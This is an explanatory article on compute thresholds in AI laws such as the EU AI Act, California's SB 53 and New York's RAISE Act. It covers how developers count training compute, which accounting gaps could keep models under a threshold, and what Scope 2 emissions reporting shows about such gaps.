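# Accounting loopholes in AI training-compute rules, and what Scope 2 emissions reporting teaches about them

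## Compute thresholds and Scope 2 emissions in brief

Several laws on advanced AI apply only to models that took more than a fixed amount of computation to train, called a compute threshold. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets one at 10^26. Developers of models above a threshold must notify, test or report in ways that other developers need not. Developers count the computation themselves, so the total depends partly on accounting conventions about which training runs to include, which computation to leave out, and which company has to count it.

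Corporate climate reporting has had the same problem for about ten years. The rules give companies some choice in how they calculate emissions from the electricity they buy, known as Scope 2 emissions. The body that wrote those rules is now revising them.

### Counting operations

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers stored with a movable decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model. Readers easily confuse it with FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has traveled, which makes FLOP per second the car's speed.

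*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip from 2020 rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. Ten thousand of these chips would need a little over five weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP and about a year to reach 10^26. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the final large run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and experiments.

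A model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts step by step as the model processes data. The first stage, pre-training, is one very large run on general text and other data that gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training then refines the model through fine-tuning on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. After release, the model uses more compute each time it answers a user, which engineers call inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of existing threshold regimes, found none that attaches a duty to inference.

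When lawmakers wrote the first thresholds, pre-training accounted for most training compute. Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Yet post-training improvements could raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. There is also no agreed standard for which stages to count. Pistillo and colleagues note that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the AI Act includes more stages.

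### Why lawmakers chose compute

The case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the observed link between training compute and performance. Performance here means a model's loss, which is the size of its errors when it predicts, for example, the next word of a text it has not seen. Loss falls along a fairly smooth curve as compute, data and the number of parameters grow together. The fitted curve is usually a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the remaining avoidable error. Developers acted on this, and the compute used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

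Lawmakers care about what a model can do, which training compute predicts only loosely. Pistillo and colleagues describe how early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, after which scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no partial credit. Either way, more compute tends to bring more capability, but nobody can forecast precisely when.

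Compute also has practical advantages for regulators. A developer can easily estimate it before training starts, from the planned size of the model and its dataset, so duties can begin before a model reaches the public. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves out universities and small firms without a separate exemption.

### What crossing a threshold brings

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack. Providers of models below the threshold must still supply documentation and have a copyright policy.

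In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in 2025, and states have since begun to regulate. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), every developer of a model above 10^26 operations will have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours. Developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must register with the state and publish a safety framework explaining how they manage severe risks. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

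California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Illinois's law takes effect in 2027 and goes furthest, because no other American jurisdiction requires AI developers to submit their safety practices to an independent audit (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*).

A developer that stays under the threshold avoids these costs, along with the disclosure and the regulator's attention. A favorable accounting convention does little for a company whose main models are many times over the threshold, but it may let a company close to the threshold escape the duties altogether, and more companies are getting close. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected, in its median case, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

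### The 2024 debate over thresholds

Heim and Koessler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter only. They concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, each imperfectly. But they argue that a filter may be crude if it is cheap, works early and is hard to evade. Training compute fits that description better than a benchmark score, which a developer might lower without weakening the model much, whereas cutting compute and changing nothing else produces a weaker model. They propose that crossing the threshold should trigger notification, evaluation and risk assessment, and that the results should decide which safeguards the developer must adopt. Their precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies closer scrutiny to online platforms with at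 least 45 million monthly users. They recommend counting only pre-training compute, because scaling laws describe pre-training and re-measuring every fine-tuned version would be impractical. Their argument about evasion holds when a developer actually uses less compute, but not when it leaves some of the compute it used out of the count.

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker mainly objected that the relationship between compute and risk keeps shifting. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters, and the average score of the best small models on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker added that scaling laws predict loss but have a poor record of predicting specific abilities, which a threshold would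 have to anticipate. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. Hooker proposed replacing the fixed threshold with one that covers the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures. The rules also did not specify how to count compute for a model made of several specialized parts, or for several models that work as one system, and Hooker warned that this would make the definition easy to manipulate.

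Legislators have mostly done what Heim and Koessler suggested and used compute thresholds to trigger reporting duties. *Beyond Training*, published two years later, still considers thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but not a way of governing a model after that. Hooker's objection to the unit applies whichever side one takes on the other questions, because a filter that decides who has legal duties needs a defined count, even if everyone agrees it is crude.

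### Scope 2 in plain terms

The Greenhouse Gas Protocol (GHG Protocol) is the body whose standards most companies use to calculate their greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 2 is its category for emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys. These emissions are released where the energy is generated, so the company cannot measure them on its own premises. For electricity, it estimates them by multiplying the amount it used by an emissions rate, and most of the debate over Scope 2 is about which rate to use.

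The location-based method uses the average emissions of the grid where the company consumes electricity. The market-based method uses the emissions attached to the contracts and certificates the company has bought. A hypothetical data center that uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour has a location-based figure of 40,000 tonnes. If its owner buys wind power certificates for all of that electricity, its market-based figure is zero. The certificates don't change the electricity the data center physically receives, and both figures are correct under the standard.

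The GHG Protocol is revising its Scope 2 standard and considering whether the market-based figure should be so easy to lower. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported in July that the Protocol planned a second public consultation for later in the year and expected to publish the new standard in 2027.

### Why the two invite comparison

Under both Scope 2 reporting and compute thresholds, a company calculates its own figure using conventions that leave some choices open. A lower figure helps a company show progress toward a climate target or keeps a developer outside a law's reach. The figures can therefore drift downward without anyone acting in bad faith. Where a rule permits two readings, each company has a reason to prefer the one that gives the lower figure, and a company that chooses the other looks worse than its competitors.

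The incentives differ, however, because every tonne removed from an emissions inventory improves the reported total a little, while omitting compute helps a developer only if it brings a model below the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and another 14% of that amount for post-training, the highest share that Heim and Koessler reported for a large model. If post-training counts, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP and the AI Act's presumption applies. If it doesn't, the model falls below the threshold. A developer at 5 × 10^25 FLOP would gain nothing from the same omission, whereas a company that left a comparable share out of its emissions inventory would cut its reported total by about an eighth, whatever its size.

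Developers have the most reason to choose a favorable accounting convention when a model's compute is near the threshold, because a small difference in the count can then determine whether the rule applies. The AI Act reduces this problem somewhat. A provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

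### Misreporting, loose conventions and efficiency

A low figure can have three quite different causes, and the remedy for one does little about the others.

| Cause | In AI training | In purchased electricity | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reporting | A developer omits a run that the rule plainly covers | A company understates its metered use | Verification and penalties |
| Lawful use of a loose convention | A developer omits a run because the rule is silent on it | A company buys cheap certificates that the standard accepts | A tighter rule |
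| Real efficiency | A better algorithm needs fewer operations | Better cooling needs less electricity | None in the accounting |

One way to tell why a developer's compute figure is low is to apply one complete counting rule to every developer. If the figure is still low under that rule, the developer used less compute. If it is low only under a narrower rule that the law permits, the low figure results from the choice of rule. If the figure does not follow even from the rule the developer says it applied, it is false.

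Real efficiency gains are common and large. Pistillo and colleagues cite research suggesting that better algorithms for language models have the same effect as doubling the training budget about every nine months. Heim and Koessler call this "natural progress rather than active circumvention". That seems right, but it still weakens the threshold, because a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can do more each year. Lawmakers can respond by moving the threshold, but changing how developers count compute would not help.

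Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, is harder to classify. Hooker lists it among the technical advances that let small models catch up with large ones. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, treat it as a way for a developer to reach comparable capabilities while staying under the threshold. Both descriptions fit, because the smaller model needs fewer operations of its own, but training the stronger model took a great deal of compute and producing its outputs took some more. Whether the saving counts as efficiency or as a gap in the rule depends on how much of that earlier compute the rule assigns to the new model.

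## What the rules count as training compute

Every compute rule so far consists of a number and a short description of what counts toward it. The numbers are easy to compare, but the descriptions are harder because American lawmakers list stages of training while European lawmakers describe the purpose of the computation.

| Rule | Threshold | Computation that counts | Status in early December 2026 |
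|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Whatever the developer used "to train" the model, with no list of stages | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10^23 FLOP, set by guideline | Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Everything meant to improve capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning | Duties apply since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
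| California SB 53 | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | The original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Same wording as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Closely follows California's law | Closely follows California's law | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

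### The European definition

Article 51 of the AI Act deals with general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its presumption of systemic risk is formally a presumption of "high impact capabilities", based on the cumulative computation used to train the model. Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, that computation covers the activities and methods meant to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment.

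The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into instructions for providers, the companies that put a model on the market. The Commission chose not to list everything that counts because training methods change too quickly. As a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, and they must always count compute that directly updates its parameters. A provider that merges existing models, or starts training from another model's parameters, adds the compute that went into those earlier models. Providers do not count safety testing or failed experiments that contributed only to the staff's knowledge. Special rules apply to synthetic data, distillation, and companies that modify someone else's model.

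At the lower threshold, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. It chose 10^23 because that is roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not meet the definition, while a model below the threshold can qualify if it is unusually versatile.

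Providers count only the operations that directly update parameters for the 10^23 test, but they count the cumulative total for the 10^25 test. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to update a model's parameters and another 4 × 10^22 to generate private training data for it. The cumulative total is 1.2 × 10^23, but only 8 × 10^22 counts toward the lower test, so the model stays below the 10^23 threshold. The same training effort therefore has two correct compute figures under one set of guidelines, much as a data center has two correct Scope 2 figures.

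The guidelines leave some uncertainty about training after release. Recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment", but the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life and expects the provider to keep monitoring total training compute after release. If a provider released a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and kept training it, the provider could cite the recital to justify leaving out the later compute. The Commission would probably disagree, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. For now, a provider that counts differently takes a legal risk, because the Commission has announced that it will base enforcement on its own interpretation.

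The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. It can fine a provider that crosses the 10^25 threshold just for failing to notify. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

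A provider that contests the presumption must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, which helps a provider just above the threshold. It will not accept that safety measures have removed the risk, because it sees those measures as part of managing a systemic risk that still exists.

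### The state laws

California's SB 53 instead lists the stages that count. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the 10^26 total covers the first training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes afterwards. Post-training therefore counts, which Executive Order 14110 had left open. The definition does not mention synthetic data or distillation, and it includes no test of when a modification becomes "material", no method for calculating the total and no tolerance for error.

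The American definitions also cover integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers), whereas the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. This difference has little effect today because developers train large models almost entirely in floating-point formats. If integer training became common, a European provider could read Article 51 as excluding integer operations, while the American definitions would still count them.

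Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for developers covered by SB 53. They must publish a framework for managing severe risks, post a report before they release a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the California Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. The compute threshold determines which models the law covers. Not every developer has all four duties, because a revenue test of $500 million a year determines which developers have the heavier obligations.

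New York's RAISE Act started out different from California's law but ended up close to it. The first version covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The cost test would have given developers a second number to calculate and could have exempted some large models. Based on Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for a final run of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could have exceeded the compute threshold by some margin without reaching the cost threshold.

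Governor Kathy Hochul approved the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendment in March 2026, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The amendment dropped the cost test. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also replaced the compute-based definition of a "large frontier developer" with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Under the original act, a first violation could have cost a developer $10 million and a later one $30 million. The law now covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

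Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the scope and substance of the three state laws as very similar, apart from the yearly outside audit that Illinois requires. Large developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

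Because the laws are so alike, a counting convention that developers adopt in one state will probably spread to the others. Regulators can still settle the convention first. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting in 2027, and New York's law gives rulemaking power to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Which companies California's law should cover is still an open question, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats it as one of the choices that will shape the state's regime for years.

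### Federal rules

The federal government has had no compute threshold in force for AI developers' safety duties since Executive Order 14110 was revoked. The order's threshold was temporary, until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report their training activities, how they protected the model's parameters, and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning, synthetic data or discarded runs counted toward either figure. The state laws kept the 10^26 figure.

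The FRONTIER Act, a House bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on July 23, 2026, would bring the figure back to federal law. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a threshold of more than 10^26 operations, which the Department of Commerce could adjust by rule. Large developers would publish a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also hire licensed outside verifiers. The bill went to two House committees in July and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

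The power to adjust the threshold by rule matters because a statute with a fixed number and definition can change only through new legislation, which took New York about three months under favorable conditions and usually takes far longer. An agency with rulemaking power could raise the number as models grow. If that power also covered the definition, the agency could close a gap in the count as soon as it noticed one.

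### Two ways to calculate the figure

The Commission's guidelines describe two methods, and providers may choose whichever suits the thing they are estimating.

The hardware method starts from the chips. A provider multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is utilization, the average share of that peak that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used Nvidia H100 chips for 370,000 chip-hours. At a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

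The architecture method starts from the model. Training consists of repeated passes through the data. In the forward pass the model makes predictions, and in the backward pass the training software works out how to adjust each parameter. The provider multiplies the number of passes by the number of operations in each. For many large language models there is a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes during training. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, with roughly two in the forward pass (one multiplication and one addition) and about four in the backward pass. The Commission applies the shortcut to a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

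In the shortcut, D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's example models went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Using the size of the dataset instead would give about 10^21 FLOP and wrongly put the model far below the 10^23 threshold.

The formula also assumes a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which route each token through only some of their parameters. If a model uses a tenth of its trillion parameters for each token, putting the full trillion into the formula overstates its compute about tenfold. The general version of the method, which counts the operations in each pass, still gives the right answer. For mixtures of experts, the guidelines largely solve the problem Hooker raised about models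 made of several specialized parts.

Both methods should give about the same total for a run, but in practice they can differ. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This can add about one forward pass, a third more computation than the architecture method counts. The Commission lets providers exclude this recomputation. The architecture method excludes it automatically, but providers that work from chip activity have to subtract it. Crashes cause a similar difference. When a run fails and restarts from its last saved state, the chips repeat some work, and the guidelines contain no instruction about the lost operations.

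The European Commission counts every operation equally, whether it uses 8 bits or 32. Precision still affects the hardware method, because chips run faster with fewer bits. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and about twice as many 8-bit ones. A provider that trained mostly in 8-bit arithmetic but calculated with the 16-bit speed would report about half its true compute, unless it had also measured utilization against the 16-bit speed.

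### When the estimate is due and how exact it must be

European providers have to make their first estimate before training starts. The Commission reasons that providers can predict the total because they allocate chips in advance. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the provider must keep checking its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission once it becomes clear that the total will exceed the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how it arrived at that number.

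The Commission considers an estimate good enough if the provider judges it accurate to within 30%. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in them. Some tolerance is sensible for a forecast, but 30% is wide near a threshold. If a provider estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 and the estimate would still meet the standard. Conversely, a provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may have used slightly less than 10^25. The guidelines ask for the provider's best judgment, which rules out deliberately choosing the low end of the range, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether a provider had done so.

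California's law also covers developers who have started training and intend to use more than 10^26 operations, so a developer cannot wait until the end of a run to find out whether it is covered. But the developer's report on a new model is due at release, when it has logs of what the chips did and most of the uncertainty in a forecast is gone.

### How utilization decides a close case

A hypothetical run shows how much can depend on one of these quantities. A developer uses 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. At peak speed, the chips would perform 2.59 × 10^26 operations. No cluster sustains peak speed, so the developer multiplies this total by utilization.

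At 40% utilization the total is 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, and the model is a frontier model under the laws of California and New York. At 35% the total is 9.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and neither law applies. The total reaches the 10^26 threshold at about 38.6% utilization. Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43% for the setups on which it trained its Llama 3 models, so a realistic assumption could fall on either side of the threshold. The Commission's examples assume 50%, which would put this run at 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

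The European Commission's 30% tolerance would not resolve the case. With 3,000 chips instead of 30,000, the same calculation gives 1.04 × 10^25 or 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP, one on each side of the EU threshold. The two figures differ by only about 14%, so a provider could defend either as a forecast.

Engineers use the word "utilization" for two different measurements. Common monitoring software reports the share of time a chip is doing anything at all, which can stay close to 100% while the chip performs less than half its peak number of operations. The hardware formula needs the share of peak operations achieved, but the Commission refers only to the average percentage of chip utilization. A provider that used the share of time instead would usually overstate its compute. Providers have less incentive to overstate compute than to understate it, but the error would still make the figure impossible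 to compare with other providers'.

After training, the developer can calculate the operations from the model's architecture and the number of tokens it processed, so it no longer has to assume a utilization rate. A regulator who received both this figure and the estimate based on utilization could check one against the other, and a gap of more than a few percent would need an explanation. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to submit both.

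### The dispute over the EU threshold

Where lawmakers set a threshold determines how many models are close enough to it for the count to matter. European governments have argued about the 10^25 threshold since before the Commission could enforce it.

Support for raising the threshold extended beyond companies and governments that wanted less regulation. Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, reported that in July 2025 France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The prominent AI scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, combined with a way for providers to rebut the presumption. So did the independent experts who helped write the risk sections of the EU's code of practice for these models, as MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025) reported.

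Much of the pressure comes from the number of models above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33. Only two of those, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok-3, were above 10^26, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would have removed most of the list. Six were between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, where an ordinary choice about utilization or post-training is enough to move a model across the threshold.

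Epoch's figures also show that nobody outside the companies can give an exact count of the models that the Act's presumption covers. Where developers published too little, Epoch inferred compute from a model's benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known compute these inferences were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the inferred figure was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

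*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that the number of models above 10^25 will keep rising, to between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. A threshold of 10^26 would only delay this growth by a few years, since Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above that level by 2030, up from a few in 2025.

Better algorithms make models trained at a fixed compute threshold more capable each year, which is a reason not to raise the threshold. But the threshold also falls further behind the largest models. Which trend should matter depends on what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold as those models improve. A lawmaker worried about a particular dangerous ability would have little reason to raise it, because reaching that ability takes less compute over time.

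The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which it adopts itself, although the European Parliament and member governments can object. It has also raised the possibility of adding further thresholds alongside the existing one, but it has not used the power. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was on its internal list of priorities for the year, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had dropped down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to an update, even though observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU then amended other parts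 of the Act through the Digital Omnibus, but the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has the threshold at 10^25.

### The American argument over 10^25

The United States is having a similar argument over a higher threshold. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal AI safety legislation, and a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP became part of the debate. On November 30, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the figure, arguing that it would extend rules meant for the most advanced systems to smaller firms and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Large, well-funded companies could absorb the costs more easily and might gain an advantage. Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to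 train, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

A start-up with ordinary venture funding could afford a final training run of 10^25 FLOP, which Heim and Koessler estimated would cost roughly $7 million. The burden on that start-up would depend on the duties the law imposes, however. California and New York reserve their most demanding requirements for developers above their revenue test, and a federal law could do the same at any compute threshold. Sacks's objection is much stronger against a law that bases every duty on compute alone.

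A lower threshold would also change who has a reason to dispute the count. A company training at 10^27 FLOP would have to leave out 90% of its compute to escape a 10^26 rule and 99% to escape a 10^25 rule, which no plausible reading of the definitions would allow. The developers with compute close to 10^25 would mostly be smaller ones.

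## Splitting one training effort into several

A developer close to a threshold can also lower its total by splitting up the training. It can stop at any point, save the parameters, and continue from the saved copy months later. If a rule treats the continuation as a separate run, the compute is divided into two smaller totals.

Pistillo and Villalobos, in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe a developer that has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. It could train a new model from scratch with enough compute to cross the threshold, and the law would apply. Or it could keep training its existing model on general-purpose data, again using less compute than the threshold.

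Suppose the original run used 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the later run uses 4 × 10^25. If the developer counts each run separately, neither reaches the 10^26 threshold, but together they total 1.2 × 10^26, which is 20% over. A developer that had planned for 1.2 × 10^26 from the start would probably have chosen a somewhat larger model, so splitting the work may reduce quality slightly, but the results should be similar.

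Pistillo and Villalobos call the later run fine-tuning, although a long run on general data looks more like continued pre-training. Pre-training and fine-tuning use the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the kind of data and the effect. A rule that counts only pre-training therefore depends heavily on what the developer calls the later run.

### How each rule treats the later run

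Executive Order 14110 covered "any model that was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. If a developer trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then modified it, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26, the order could be read as covering the finished model or as counting only the original training, which fell below the threshold. The order did not make clear which reading was right.

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was more specific. It would have covered a fine-tuned model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26. In the example, the later run is large enough but the starting model is too small, so on Pistillo and Villalobos's reading the bill would not have counted the later run.

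SB 53 closes this gap because its total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative. The developer in the example must report 1.2 × 10^26, as it would under New York's identical wording.

The phrase "other material modifications" still leaves some room at the margin. It suggests that fine-tuning counts because it is one kind of material modification, so a developer with a model at 9.9 × 10^25 might argue that a small round of fine-tuning is not material. A later run half the size of the original is material on any reading. SB 53 also covers developers that intend to exceed the threshold. A developer that planned both runs is therefore covered when the original run begins, while one that decided on the later run after release is covered only from that decision.

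The European Union counts the runs together as stages of one model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and includes any later development by the provider or someone acting on its behalf, before or after release. If each run in the example used a tenth as much compute, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold. The provider's duty to notify the Commission may therefore arise before the later run begins.

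Calling the result a new model would not help, because the provider must also count the compute used to produce any parameters it starts training from. Different rules apply if another company carries out the later run.

### The 15% proposal

Adding every later run to a model's total would give regulators more runs than they could follow, because developers fine-tune models constantly, often to make them safer or more useful. Fine-tuning usually takes very little compute, sometimes less than 0.01% of what pre-training uses, according to estimates cited by Pistillo and Villalobos. They also point out that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024.

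They therefore propose that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model. In the example, the later run uses 50% as much compute as the original, so the developer would count it.

The 15% figure comes from a calculation based on Chinchilla, a 2022 study by DeepMind of how a model's loss falls as compute grows. In that study, loss is roughly proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that measurements of loss vary by about 1% (one standard deviation), so an improvement has to be about 2% before one can be 95% confident that it is real. The increase in compute needed to cut loss by 2% is:

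0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4% more compute, which they round up to 15% to avoid false alarms.

This is sound evidence for a long run on general data, the kind of training Chinchilla measured, but weak evidence for fine-tuning on chosen examples or for reinforcement learning, which can improve particular skills with far less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge this, showing three families of models whose test scores rose after fine-tuning with less than 10% of the original compute and citing a method that greatly improved results with between 0.1% and 1%. They answer that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. Even if they are right, a lawmaker worried about a specific dangerous skill may care little whether training created the skill or brought it out.

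The line also depends on how precisely researchers can measure loss. If measurements varied by 0.5% instead of 1%, a 1% improvement would be detectable, and the same formula would put the line at about 7%, even though the model would be no more or less dangerous.

The proposal would have excluded almost all the post-training that developers were doing at the time, including the 14% case that Heim and Koessler reported. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning makes little difference to the total, but that is not true of a later run half the size of the original.

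A fixed percentage also creates a second threshold that developers can stay below. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 1.3 × 10^25, the fine-tuning is 14.4% of the pre-training compute and the official total stays at 9 × 10^25. With 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP of fine-tuning, the share is 15.6% and the total rises to 1.04 × 10^26. Under the proposal, a developer could use up to about 1.15 × 10^26 FLOP without crossing the 10^26 threshold.

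Repeated small runs could leave more compute uncounted. Two rounds of fine-tuning, each adding 14% to the compute already used, would take a model from 8 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26 operations without either round reaching 15%. Pistillo and Villalobos anticipate this by applying their test to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate". This works only if the developer compares the sum of all rounds with the original run. Here the two rounds add up to about 30% of the original, so both would count.

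### Run, model, family or period

These disputes are about what a compute figure should cover. A law could apply its threshold to a single run, a model, a family of related models, or everything a company trains in a given period, and the choice can more than double the total.

Suppose that in one year a developer uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments and 3 × 10^25 on a large run that it abandons. It then carries out the original and later runs from the example, and finally uses 1 × 10^25 each to make a coding version and a medical version of the resulting model.

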